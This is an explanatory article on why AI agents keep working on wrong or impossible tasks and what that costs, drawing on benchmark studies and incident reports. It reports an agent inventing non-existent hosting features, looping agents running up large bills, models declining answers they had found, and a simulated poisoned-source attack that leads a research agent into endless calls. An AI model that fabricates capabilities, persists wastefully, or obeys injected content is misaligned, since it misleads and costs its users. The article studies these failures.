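# Why AI agents keep working on wrong or impossible tasks, and what it costs

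## What an AI agent does and when its work is wasted

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task through many steps, using tools such as a command line, a file editor or a web search. People use agents, often unsupervised, to repair software, collect information and run other programs. Agents frequently carry on with a task they have misread or cannot finish, and each further step costs money and takes time. They also sometimes give up on tasks they could have completed in a few more steps.

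### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold, which many engineers call a "harness". This is the software around the model that supplies tools, calls the model repeatedly and sets limits. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold combines the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools into one text and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to list the files in a folder. If it requests a tool, the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model for the next step.

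Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a short example in its developer documentation. A user asks the model to fix the failing tests in one file. The model first requests a test run, and three tests fail. It then reads the file and its tests. Next, it edits the file and requests another test run, and all three tests pass. In the fourth step, it reports in plain text that the bug is fixed. The loop ends because this reply contains no tool request.

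The basic loop repeats until the model writes a message without a tool request or a limit is reached. The scaffold does not check whether the task is done or even possible, so unless a limit ends the loop, stopping depends on the same model that may have misread the task. A refused tool call can also prolong the loop. The model receives the refusal as the call's result and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

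Models read and write text in units called tokens, each about four characters, or three quarters of an English word, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. Providers bill by the token and charge more for what the model writes (output) than for what it reads (input). A model's context is everything it reads before a step: the instructions, the tool descriptions, the request and the record of all earlier steps, including the text of every file it has opened. A run is one attempt at a task, from the first step to the last.

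### Why long runs cost more than proportionally

The scaffold sends the whole record again at each step, so the model reads the result of step 1 at step 2, at step 3 and at every step after that. Take a context that starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 a step, which is less than the 2,500 tokens that Anthropic gives for an average web page. The model reads 10,000 tokens at step 1, 12,000 at step 2 and 108,000 at step 50. With a starting context *A* and growth *g* per step, the total input over *n* steps is

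*nA* + *g* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

The first term grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the second grows roughly with the square of that number. Over 50 steps, the terms are 0.5 million and 2.45 million tokens, for a total of 2.95 million. Over 100 steps, they are 1 million and 9.9 million, for a total of 10.9 million, so doubling the steps multiplies the input by about 3.7.

Providers reduce this cost by caching. They store the processed form of text the model has already read and charge less when the model reads it again. Anthropic charges between a fortieth and a tenth of the normal input price for repeated text, depending on the model, and 25% more than the normal input price to store new text for five minutes. The table applies Claude Sonnet 5.5's list prices ($2 per million input tokens, $0.20 for repeats) to the example. It leaves out the model's output and assumes that the earlier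 text is in the cache at every step.

| Steps | Tokens read at the last step | Input tokens in total | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28,000 | 190,000 | $0.38 | $0.10 |
| 50 | 108,000 | 2.95 million | $5.90 | $0.84 |
| 100 | 208,000 | 10.9 million | $21.80 | $2.66 |

Caching lowers the price of these tokens but not their number, and going from 50 to 100 steps still more than triples the bill. Caching works only while the beginning of the text stays exactly the same, and Bolin lists changing tools mid-conversation among the things that can break it.

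Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, found that input accounts for most of the cost of coding runs, even with caching. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.94 between token use and the number of model calls across 35 releases of a coding agent.

Many scaffolds also replace older steps in the record with a summary when the record nears the limit of what the model can read at once. Anthropic warns that the summary may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation, so an agent on a long run can lose part of the wording of its task.

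### Four situations

An agent's late steps cost the most, so it matters what the agent is doing when it takes them. Four quite different situations can lead to similar bills.

A task may be infeasible, meaning that no sequence of permitted actions can complete it in the given environment. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gives a coding example in which an agent must repair a crash on empty input and verify the repair, but cannot read the test files. The agent can make the repair but cannot verify it, so it should keep the repair and report that verification is incomplete. The paper pairs this example with one in which a version-control command fails once and succeeds on the next try. After a single failed command, an agent often cannot tell a lasting barrier from a temporary fault, so trying again is reasonable.

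Or the agent has misunderstood the task: it could do what the user wants but is doing something else. Suppose a user asks for a faster "export" and means the button that customers press. The code also contains a nightly export job, and the agent spends forty steps speeding that up. All tests pass and the job really is faster, so nothing in the results points to the mistake. Only a question to the user, or a closer reading of the request, would have caught it. (Sometimes the request itself is wrong, as when a user reports a crash that the current code already handles. The agent should then check and say so.)

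A task can also be feasible but too hard for the agent. For example, a program might crash once in a thousand runs because two processes write to the same record at the same moment. An experienced engineer with the same tools would find the cause, while the agent patches one symptom after another. Bai and colleagues ran eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real software projects, and all eight failed the same 100 tasks. Some of those tasks may be infeasible rather than hard, since a faulty test that rejects correct repairs would also make every model fail. The difference matters because a stronger model or a person can take over a hard task, but an infeasible one requires somebody to change the environment or the request.

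Finally, an agent may keep working after it has finished the task. *Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) describes two hypothetical agents that make the same correct edit at step 10. One submits it immediately. The other takes 40 more steps to rerun tests, inspect related code and review its changes, and a benchmark gives both the same credit. At the growth rate in the table, the first agent would have read 190,000 tokens and the second 2.95 million, about 94 per cent of them after the correct edit.

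Some of that work is needed, because the agent cannot see the tests that will judge it and can get evidence only by checking. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) gives a clearer example of waste. In an experimental condition that asked for maximum certainty, the model GLM-5.2 went back over the acceptance criteria after its last edit, when every test was already passing. Extra work can also do harm. Cim and colleagues found that in 1 to 8 per cent of runs that had reached a correct repair, later edits broke it and the run failed.

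### False continuation and false abort

False continuation means continuing a run that cannot or will not succeed, and false abort means stopping a run that would have succeeded. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measures false continuation as the share of infeasible tasks on which the agent goes ahead instead of stopping. This measure means little without the agent's results on feasible tasks, because an agent that always quit before its first action would score perfectly but be useless.

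Researchers also use different methods to label whether an agent can succeed. Cheng and colleagues remove a tool that the task needs, such as the payment interface for a payment, so their label describes the task and its environment. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) let an agent finish a run, then replay the record and ask the model at each step whether it can still succeed. Their label depends on how the run ended. It covers tasks beyond the agent's ability, which the missing-tool method is not designed to detect, but it also covers runs that failed through bad luck. A model that estimates a 50% chance of success halfway through a run and continues is counted as wrong if the run then fails.

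Outside experiments, false aborts are probably harder to notice than runs that go on too long, because the cost of a long run shows up on a bill, while nothing records that a stopped run would have succeeded.

### Failure and waste

A run can fail without being wasted. Suppose an attempt costs $1 and has a one-in-five chance of repairing a fault that costs its owner $50. Five attempts cost $5 and on average produce one repair, so they are worth paying for even though most fail. A failed attempt may also rule out a cause, which helps whoever tries next if the agent reports it.

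Waste depends on what the agent could have known at the time. *Knowing When to Stop* defines *t** as the step at which the agent has enough evidence to know what it should do, and looks for excess persistence only after that step. In the case of the unreadable test files, the first refused attempt and a look at the file permissions are investigation, but the tenth attempt to open the same file is waste. Whether the steps in between are waste depends on how much time and compute another step would take and how likely it is to change the outcome.

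Successful runs can contain waste too. Cim and colleagues found that, for the two models they studied most fully, a median of 35 to 60 per cent of the steps in successful runs came after the first correct repair. This is an upper limit on the waste, because they identified that repair afterwards, by running every saved version of the code against tests the agent never saw.

According to *Done, But Still Working* (2026), stopping recorded coding runs at the ideal moment could save 73 to 90 per cent. About half of the saving comes from stopping when the repair is correct, and half from abandoning runs that never succeed. Both require information that the agent does not have, so even a better agent would have saved less. How much less depends on the warning signs available during the run.

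### Limits from outside

Operators who do not want to rely on the model to decide when to stop can set a limit. The common kinds of limit measure different things.

A step limit caps the number of passes through the loop. It is easy to set but doesn't account for the price of each step. In the example above, the agent reads more than ten times as much at step 50 as at step 1. A step limit can also cut off ordinary work. A two-step limit would have ended Anthropic's four-step repair before the edit.

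A token budget counts text and can be either a hard limit or advisory. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tested whether agents could turn their own abilities into something cheap and reusable under a hard budget. The scaffold cut off 21 of 60 runs when they reached the limit, and eight of those had not delivered the required output file, although the agents had tools for tracking how many tokens they had used. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an advisory budget, a countdown that the model sees and should use to finish in time but that isn't enforced. The countdown counts each piece of text once, even if the scaffold sends it many times. The 50-step example would therefore use roughly 100,000 tokens of such a budget but be billed for 2.95 million input tokens.

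A spending cap limits the money spent on a run, usually the cost of the model's tokens. It does not cover the real-world resources the agent commits, such as goods ordered or warehouse space filled, which Lin and colleagues call the external budget. Spending can also exceed the cap, because the software receives the price of a response only after the response arrives. In *Budgets*, Avilla (2026) set a deliberately low cap of ten cents on an agent assigned to write a market overview. The agent stopped at twelve cents, after eleven tool calls and before it had written anything. This cap pauses a run and keeps its files and history, so Avilla could raise it to $5, and the agent finished the overview for a total of $1.83. A cap that ended the run permanently would have caused a false abort.

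## Reported cases of agents that kept going

Published stories about runaway agents usually describe a large bill and a model that did not stop, but they often lack the detail needed to tell what kept the run going. The model may have decided to take another step, a fault in the scaffold may have restarted the run repeatedly, or a timer may have launched it again after it ended. A missing cap or an account that refills itself does not start a loop, but it can let the loop go further.

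### Devin and the Railway deployment

Answer.AI, an AI research company, spent a month testing the coding agent Devin and published the results in January 2025. Devin takes requests through Slack, a chat program, and works in its own computing environment with a browser, a code editor and a command line. Husain, Flath and Whitaker report in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025) that one task they gave Devin was to put several applications into a single deployment on Railway, a hosting service, so that the applications could share a database during testing.

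Railway does not support this, but Devin spent over a day trying various approaches and made up Railway features. The user eventually concluded that the task was impossible, adding "if I understand correctly". The team reports how long the attempt took but not how much it cost.

The model seems to have chosen to continue. Devin kept changing its approach, which a program stuck in a restart loop would not do, and the team mentions no technical fault. But the team did not publish the steps of the run, so outsiders can't tell whether the scaffold included an instruction to keep trying. The team had also hoped to leave Devin working while they were in meetings, which would make a day-long dead end easier to miss.

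Of the 20 tasks in the test, 14 failed, three succeeded and three were inconclusive. The team listed the Railway task as inconclusive because they considered it "ill-defined". In one of the 14 failures, Devin had to collect an author's 25 most recent papers from Google Scholar, which the team thought should be straightforward with existing browser software. Devin got stuck reading the web pages and, in the team's words, "went to sleep". The task was probably feasible but too hard for Devin.

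In another task, the user's request rested on a wrong assumption. The user asked Devin why a setup script was failing to pass on a login key, but the cause lay outside the script. Devin examined the script and never suggested that the cause might be elsewhere.

People kept going too long as well. One team member spent several hours trying to salvage Devin's attempts at a feature, then gave up and wrote it in about 90 minutes. The team found this kind of work more frustrating than the failures themselves. They also could not find a pattern that predicted which tasks would work, which makes it hard to know when to give up. Devin's first success, copying data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet, took about an hour, so a strict half-hour limit would have stopped it before it finished.

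These results describe a product from early 2025 and are no guide to how often current agents fail.

### Two accounts that refilled themselves

Reed Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, writes in *AI makes mistakes, too* (2026) that a software glitch had erased his conversations with Codex. After reinstalling the app, he asked Codex to revive an ambitious project. The agent kept reviewing the same data on a computer that he could reach only remotely, and he wasn't checking it because he was travelling in Europe with a poor connection. He mentions no obstacle that blocked the work.

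He noticed the loop through his payments. OpenAI had been charging him $5 at a time, sometimes more than 20 times a day, for a total of just under $500. OpenAI did not give him a refund.

When Albergotti asked Codex what had happened, it replied that the agent had taken the project's prompt, which Codex itself had written, "too literally". If that is right, the agent misunderstood the task. The prompt's wording may have called for repeated review, which the agent then carried out. But Codex gave this explanation afterwards, and Albergotti publishes neither the prompt nor a log to check it against. The scaffold may also have been at fault, since the app had already malfunctioned once.

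Whatever the cause, Codex could keep going because it could automatically buy more credit whenever it ran out, and Albergotti had never set a limit on how often. Without these top-ups, it would have stopped when the existing credit was gone, whether or not the project was going well.

*This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Branden Jenkins, the chief executive of the software company Maxio, was working on a coding project with Claude over a weekend, partly from his phone. While out at dinner, he looked at his usage dashboard and saw that the session had cost $1,000. His account also refilled itself, in steps of $1,000, and he had none of the limits that require many of his staff to ask for approval.

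The agent gets the blame in the headline, and Jenkins says much of the waste comes from agents' mistakes. But he also says he kept approving what the agent offered until the work had gone somewhere he didn't want. This was therefore a gradual misunderstanding in which a person took part throughout. Lichtenberg describes no technical obstacle or unattended loop, so the case is weak evidence that an agent will keep going by itself.

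The size of the refill also affects how soon someone can notice the spending. Albergotti's card had many small charges that he could have spotted within a day. With $1,000 refills, nothing appears on the card between one large charge and the next.

### The accounting agent

Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, reported a much larger loss in *AI Risk and Resilience* (2026), which is based on what Mandiant and Google's threat researchers had observed. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) summarises the case study. With no attacker involved, an accounting agent entered a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls (requests to another program or online service) in less than an hour. The calls cost about $50,000, and the incident disrupted live business transactions.

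Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, attributes further details to the Mandiant report. According to him, a global financial-services provider had assigned the agent to resolve anomalies in its ledger. The agent encountered a corrupted empty value, the tool that should have formatted the record failed, and the agent repeatedly tried to correct it. The agent also had permission to change the billing databases, which could explain how the loop affected live transactions.

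These details deserve more caution than the totals because Help Net Security's article does not include them, and because Churchill's company, Workloft, runs its own agents and presents its safeguards alongside the case. Neither account identifies who noticed the loop.

If Churchill's description is accurate, the agent responded to a failed tool by trying harder when it should have passed the record to a person. It made over four calls a second at an average cost of about $3.33 each, which suggests that repeated calls were not the only reason for the high bill. At Claude Sonnet 5.5's input price, $3.33 buys about 1.7 million tokens, about fifteen times what the example agent in the previous section reads at its fiftieth step. The calls may therefore have been very large, gone to a much more expensive model, or included charges for another paid service.

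The speed is also hard to explain with a single agent loop, because an agent that waits for each result before choosing its next step would struggle to make four large requests a second. Many copies may have been working in parallel, or software around the model may have repeated failed requests automatically. The published figures don't show whether either happened, so it is unclear how many of the 15,000 calls the model itself chose.

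The lack of a spending cap is easier to establish. The agent was spending more than $800 a minute, and nothing stopped it before the bill reached about $50,000. A daily spending report would have arrived hours too late.

### Loops in the surrounding software

Sometimes the model may have had little to do with the repetition. In a post on OpenAI's forum titled *GPT-5.6*, a user reported that Codex used up an entire usage allowance on July 29 without producing anything. The user had assigned it a set of coding tasks for several agents, but the app repeatedly went blank or restarted and slowed the computer until it was barely usable.

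The user examined the local logs and reported about 25,000 calls and 76 restarts in one session. The user thinks the app was stuck in a cycle of restarting and compaction, which replaces older steps with a summary. Larger jobs had finished normally earlier that month, so a software fault is more plausible than an unusually demanding task. This is only one user's diagnosis, but if it is correct, a model that was better at judging when to stop would not have helped, because the app kept starting the work again.

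A timer can have a similar effect. The Ukrainian news report *Розробник втратив тисячі доларів, залишивши ШІ-помічника працювати на всю ніч* (24tv.ua) retells a Reddit user's account of a $6,000 bill. The user had scheduled Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to do routine work every 30 minutes and left it running overnight with no proper stopping condition or effective spending limit.

According to the report, much of the cost came from cache expiry. Claude Code had kept processed text for one hour by default, but Anthropic had shortened this to five minutes. By the next launch, the stored text had expired, so the system had to process and store an 800,000-token history again.

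The mechanism makes sense, but it would not produce an amount that large. At the Sonnet 5.5 prices given earlier, storing 800,000 tokens costs $2, so 48 launches in a day would cost $96. With a model ten times as expensive, they would still cost only $960. The report also mentions thousands of requests a minute, which does not fit one launch every half-hour. Either the agent did far more on each launch than the explanation suggests, or some of the figures are wrong.

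Developers also report loops as ordinary software bugs. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), a paper on infinite loops in agents, cites a 2024 report that a setting allowing agents to delegate work led to an infinite loop in CrewAI, a framework for running several agents together. The paper also cites a 2026 report from users of LangGraph, another agent framework, in which an agent looped until it hit the framework's recursion limit. The limit ended the run with an error, and runs that end this way are much less likely to be covered in the news.

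### A nine-day conversation

Agents can run for a long time without costing much. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) tested whether someone other than an agent's owner could make the agent waste the owner's resources. The researchers asked two agents a question about how agents coordinate, and the agents then replied to each other for at least nine days. The conversation had no natural end, and nothing blocked the agents. The researchers were watching because they had set up the conversation.

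The exchange had used about 60,000 tokens by the time of writing. That would cost 12 cents at Sonnet 5.5's input price, or more if the count leaves out text the agents read repeatedly. The accounting agent spent about $50,000 in under an hour, so a run's length is a poor guide to its cost.

The researchers got the idea from an earlier incident in which two agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly. Their owner thought it was an infinite loop, even though he or she had direct access to the agents, and panicked and shut one of them down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages to write more.

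In other attempts in the same case study, a monitoring task led to two endless loops in the command line, and a request to relay messages led to a scheduled job with no end date. These programs can keep running after the model finishes. They use tokens only if they call a model, but they can occupy a computer indefinitely.

### Attacks and deliberate spending

The two agents in *Agents of Chaos* talked for nine days because someone set out to waste resources. According to SC Media, the security company Forcepoint simulated a more expensive version of that attack. A research agent consulted a poisoned source that kept returning more "related topics" to investigate, and the agent followed them as its instructions required. Without limits, it made 500 calls at a simulated cost of $10, while an agent with several limits made one call and spent $0.02.

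Forcepoint chose the 500-call maximum and the $0.02 price per call for the demonstration, so the $10 total is not an estimate of real damage. The company had not seen this attack outside a simulation.

The scenario comes from OWASP, which publishes lists of software security risks. OWASP uses "unbounded consumption" for applications that lack proper controls on their use of resources. This category rose from tenth place in its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications to sixth in 2026. The rise reflects growing concern and does not measure how often such incidents happen.

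OWASP's description also shows why limits on individual requests can miss the problem. In its example, the cost of one turn rises from about $0.001 to $0.50 by turn 100 as the context grows. If the rise is steady, the whole session costs about $25, but no single request looks alarming. In TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?*, Forcepoint warns that a badly configured automation or a long session can produce the same kind of bill without an attacker.

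Some people also spend heavily on purpose, which is known as "tokenmaxxing". The hope was that heavy use would show what AI was good for, but IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills* describes businesses as generally past that phase. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burns through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* (2026) covers an extreme example, in which three people ran about 100 Codex agents for 30 days. OpenAI, which employs OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, paid the bill. The 7.6 million requests cost about 17 cents each, roughly a twentieth of the average cost of the accounting agent's calls.

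### What case reports can and cannot show

The Railway case is good evidence that an agent can spend a long time on an impossible task without recognising the obstacle. The other cases show how an unattended computer, a timer or automatic payments can turn repetition into a large bill. One credible case is enough to show that a failure can happen, and operators can use it to check their own settings.

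Case reports cannot show how often agents keep going when they should stop. A case becomes widely known only if somebody notices the problem, publishes it and attracts attention, which is easier for a technology editor or a chief executive. There is no matching count of runs that stopped at the right moment. False aborts, where an agent quits a task it should have continued, are harder to notice and are probably missing almost entirely.

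Many expensive runs may go unreported. According to SC Media, Forcepoint researcher Jyotika Singh points out that security teams rarely watch cloud bills and finance departments rarely examine how agents are designed. At a large company, a loop that costs a few hundred dollars could go unnoticed in the monthly bill.

Collecting more cases does not show how often agents keep going on wrong or impossible tasks. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a review by the security company Cyera, counts 137 incidents in which agents caused real damage. Its text assigns 19 of them to financial harm, but its chart shows 10. That category also mixes runaway bills with losses by trading agents. Even with a consistent count, calculating a rate would require the total number of agent runs. A study of recorded runs is better suited to finding a rate.

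It is even harder to find out why an agent kept going. To tell whether the model chose to continue or a scaffold fault kept it running, an investigator needs the complete record of what the model read and wrote, and the software's log of restarts and repeated requests. The forum user consulted logs, but Albergotti had mainly Codex's explanation. Even a full record of one run would not show whether the agent would do the same again, or whether a different instruction would have changed the outcome. To learn that, researchers need repeated runs in which they change one condition at a time.

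## Where the tokens go in recorded agent runs

To measure wasted effort, researchers give many agents the same tasks and record every step. Several of these studies use the 500 bug-fixing tasks of SWE-bench Verified. For each task, the agent receives a bug report and a copy of the project's code. It edits the code, and the benchmark runs tests the agent has not seen. If they pass, the task counts as solved. Experts estimated how long each fix would take a professional developer, from under 15 minutes to over four hours.

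Bai and colleagues ran eight models on all 500 tasks, four times each, for 16,000 runs in total. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Coder and Kimi-K2. They all ran in the OpenHands scaffold, which kept the full record of earlier steps in the context. Nobody intervened during the runs.

### Most of the bill is for rereading

On average, a coding run used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-answer question about code, and about 1,200 times as many as a conversation about a coding problem. Input accounted for most of the difference. The paper calls the growth of input "exponential", but when the context grows steadily, input rises more slowly than that, roughly quadratically, as described earlier.

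Bai and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 30 per cent of its steps exploring the code, 34 per cent making the repair and 17 per cent testing, with the rest going to setup and finishing. In every phase, cached text that the model had already read made up the largest part of the bill, although an output token costs far more than a cached one. In one run that they traced step by step, the cost of rereading rose slowly, while sudden jumps in cost came when the agent opened files, ran tests or wrote scripts.

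*EvoCode-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents on tasks with several rounds of requests, shows the same imbalance. Its 13 agents used about 24.1 billion input tokens and 333 million output tokens, or about 72 input tokens for each output token.

### How much runs of the same task differ

Bai and colleagues write that runs of the same task can differ by up to 30 times in total tokens. They also report that a model's highest-token run of a task uses, on average over 500 tasks, about twice as many tokens as its lowest. Both can be true because 30 is the maximum difference, not the average. If a model's runs differed by a factor of 1.5 on 490 tasks and by a factor of 30 on the other ten, the average would be about 2.1. The larger figure may also be higher because it compares runs by different models. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used an average of more than 1.5 million more tokens per task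 than GPT-5.

A few very long runs can account for most of the steps. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, ran the model Kimi-K3 in several scaffolds on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which agents must choose among many unfamiliar tools. In the OpenHands scaffold, about 10 per cent of the runs accounted for 73 per cent of all steps. Cutting off those runs would save many steps, but the figure does not show how many of the runs eventually succeeded.

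### Whether spending more helps

Tasks that used more tokens had lower success rates, but this may be because hard tasks take more work. Bai and colleagues therefore also ranked each model's four runs of the same task by cost. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. When they ranked the runs by output tokens instead, accuracy fell at the higher token counts.

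This comparison holds the model and task constant, so differences in task difficulty cannot explain the result. The extra tokens may still have been useful, because an agent that makes an early mistake may need more steps to recover and might have failed without them.

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) recorded 21,730 runs by nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. On six of the nine benchmarks, models that used more tokens tended to be more accurate. But raising a model's reasoning effort, a setting that lets it write more before it acts, did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

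Zeng and colleagues found a similar limit with the newer Kimi-K3. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high increased its success rate from 69.7 to 78.4 per cent. Going from high to maximum effort used another 0.8 million output tokens without a measurable improvement, and 81 per cent of the additional tokens went to tasks whose outcome stayed the same.

*SREGym* (2026) tests how well agents diagnose and repair faults in running computer systems. Token use did not predict success across combinations of agent and model. Codex used the most tokens but succeeded less often than Claude Code. Extra tokens can help, up to a point that varies with the model and the task.

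### Tasks that every model solved or failed

The strongest evidence of persistence in Bai and colleagues' study is that the eight models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks they all failed than on the 230 they all solved. The average increase was under 0.5 million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 but about 2 million for Kimi-K2. If the models could recognise tasks beyond their ability, they might stop early and use fewer tokens on the failures.

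Bai and colleagues suggest, based on the token counts, that the models lack a reliable way to recognise an unsolvable task and stop. But even an agent with perfect judgement would use more tokens on harder tasks, because it would need to investigate before it could know to give up. And an agent that submits a plausible but wrong repair may have seen no sign of failure, particularly since the tests are hidden.

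The differences between models are harder to attribute to the tasks, because every model attempted the same 100. But Kimi-K2 also used more tokens than GPT-5 on the tasks that both solved. A model that uses twice as many tokens on every task will show twice the increase on hard tasks, even if it is no worse at stopping. Each model's percentage increase would be a better test than the difference in tokens.

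Developers' estimates of how long tasks would take only weakly predicted token use. The rank correlation was 0.32, where 1 means the two rankings match and 0 means they are unrelated. About 7 per cent of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. The weak correlation does not rule out difficulty as the cause of high token use, because a repair that is easy for a developer may still be hard for a model.

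Other studies also find that failed runs are longer. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared three scaffolds on two versions of SWE-bench and found that failed runs were 12.6 to 82.5 per cent longer than successful ones. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) cites an earlier study, SWE-Effi, in which failed attempts used up to four times the resources of successful ones.

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) tested how much of this pattern comes from task difficulty. Across all tasks, every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14 to 112 per cent. But when the paper compared successful and failed runs of the same task, using 416 tasks that some agents solved and others failed, the successful runs were 10 per cent longer on average and were longer on 63 per cent of the tasks.

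Much of the extra length of failed runs may therefore come from harder tasks. But the successful and failed runs being compared on each task come from different agents, and more thorough agents may both take more steps and solve more tasks. All 416 tasks were feasible, since each was solved by at least one agent. The result is a reason not to cut off long runs on feasible tasks, but it can't show what agents do when success is impossible.

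*EvoCode-Bench* controls for the growth of context over a long session by comparing attempts at the same round. The failing attempts still used more output tokens. The paper notes that this does not prove extra effort causes failure, because code in a bad state could cause both.

### Repeated steps and missed stopping points

Some researchers count particular actions, because token counts do not show what the agent was doing. Bai and colleagues found many more repeated views and edits of the same files in the more expensive runs of a task. Longer runs may explain some of this increase, because an agent that takes more steps has more chances to return to a file. Even on the 230 tasks that every model solved, around half of the file actions by Qwen3-Coder, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi-K2 were repeats.

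It often makes sense for an agent to return to a file, such as to check an edit, but repeating a search that has just failed, without changing anything, is harder to justify. *Inside the Scaffold* cites a study of three coding agents in which failing runs contained cycles of actions that the agents repeated without adapting to the results.

MAST, a classification of agent failures from the University of California, Berkeley, has separate labels for repeating steps, not recognising that a task is complete, and stopping too soon. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists their prevalence as 15.7, 12.4 and 6.2 per cent. An operator can't use these figures alone to decide which error to worry about more, because they don't measure what each error costs.

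The same paper shows that a repeated step is a poor sign of waste. With Gemini 3 Flash, the repetition label applied to 71 per cent of successful runs and 59 per cent of failed ones. A rule that stopped an agent whenever it repeated a step would have interrupted most of the successful runs.

Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search 1,634 run records from three benchmarks for various behaviours. In about 40 per cent of failed tasks, the agent met an obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. This figure doesn't separate obstacles that made the task impossible from those the agent could have worked around, or measure how long the agent continued afterwards.

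The recorded runs also contain evidence against stopping at the first obstacle. On two of the benchmarks, almost every run included a failed tool call, even when the agent solved the task. Agents that corrected a failed call or a missed instruction during a run were 1.5 to 4 times more likely to succeed.

In the recorded runs, agents also likely gave up on some tasks they could have completed. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, agents are instructed not to guess. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, declined to answer even after finding the right information because they were unsure it was enough.

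### Text that an agent could have left out

Zeng and colleagues tried to measure waste more directly, and with newer models than Bai and colleagues used. Their six models include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. A language model acting as a judge read the complete record of each run and marked text that the agent could have left out without losing useful work. The judge looked for four things:

- restating information already in the context
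- fetching the same unchanged information again
- padding, such as announcing an action just before taking it
- detours, meaning exploration that seemed reasonable at the time but turned out to be unnecessary

The judge marked about 18 per cent of output tokens as waste, and detours generally made up the largest part. Better judgement about when to stop would not remove all of this waste, because an agent often has to explore to find which path works.

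To test the judge, the researchers deleted restatements and padding from Kimi-K3's reasoning while it worked. On SWE-bench Verified, they removed 41 per cent of the reasoning and the success rate barely changed, at 89.5 per cent compared with 89.0. On MCP-Atlas, they removed 46 per cent and the rate fell from 65.0 to 62.3. Deleting all the reasoning lowered the rates much more, to 73.0 and 56.0 per cent.

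The judge did worse at the start of runs. In a separate test on MCP-Atlas, the researchers deleted marked text after the first step only, and the success rate fell from 75.3 to 65.6 per cent, apparently because some text that looked redundant had been useful.

The 18 per cent is a share of output tokens, so the wasted share of the bill may differ. A repeated request for a file takes only a few output tokens, but it can add thousands of input tokens that the model processes again at every later step. Some providers also hide or summarise their models' reasoning, so the judge had less to examine.

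For all six models, failed runs generally had a higher share of waste in their visible messages and tool calls than successful runs. Longer runs did not consistently have a higher share than shorter ones.

Part of the waste came from the scaffolds. Three of them started SWE-bench tasks in the wrong Python environment, so in many runs the agents hit import errors and retried. One of the three, Kimi Code CLI, also offered a timeout setting that its own software rejected, so the model had to repeat the call. Counting retries alone would make these faults look like persistence by the model.

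A larger gap in the method is that it can miss effort spent on something that cannot succeed, because the judge checks for unnecessary text. When Zeng and colleagues cut off internet access, agents often kept retrying installations or looking for other ways to reach the unavailable resources. They produced substantially more output, but the measured share of waste fell because the judge rated many of the retries as reasonable.

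### Logs from everyday use

In ordinary use, unlike in benchmark runs, people can answer an agent's questions and interrupt it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people work with Claude Code. It measured turns, which begin when the agent starts working and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. A task can take several turns.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes, and by early January 2026 that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes. It has declined somewhat since mid-January. Turn length is a poor measure of waste, because a long turn may contain ambitious work that goes well.

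New users interrupted the agent in about 5 per cent of turns, and experienced users in around 9 per cent. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of cases, and because the agent was "slow, hanging, or excessive" in 17 per cent. If the 17 per cent applies equally to both groups, new users interrupted about 0.9 per cent of turns for that reason and experienced users about 1.5 per cent.

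This figure does not measure how often agents wrongly keep working, because some of those interruptions were probably about slow software, and some users will have stopped an agent that was about to succeed. Other users will have failed to notice that an agent was making no progress.

Claude Code also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. About 12 per cent of its stops were to request missing credentials or access, which it may have needed to continue, and another 13 per cent were to clarify vague or incomplete requests. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Claude also classified the reasons for stopping, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying records.

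The data on turns and interruptions come from interactive sessions, in which a person starts the work and can step in. A later Anthropic study also used interactive sessions, about 400,000 of them between October 2025 and April 2026. Unattended runs, where a loop can last longest, are harder to study. When customers build their own agents on Anthropic's models, the company has no reliable way to connect separate requests into a session, so an agent that looped for an hour could appear in its data as thousands of unrelated requests.

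### Why the measures disagree

None of the common measures counts waste directly, and each can rank the same agents differently.

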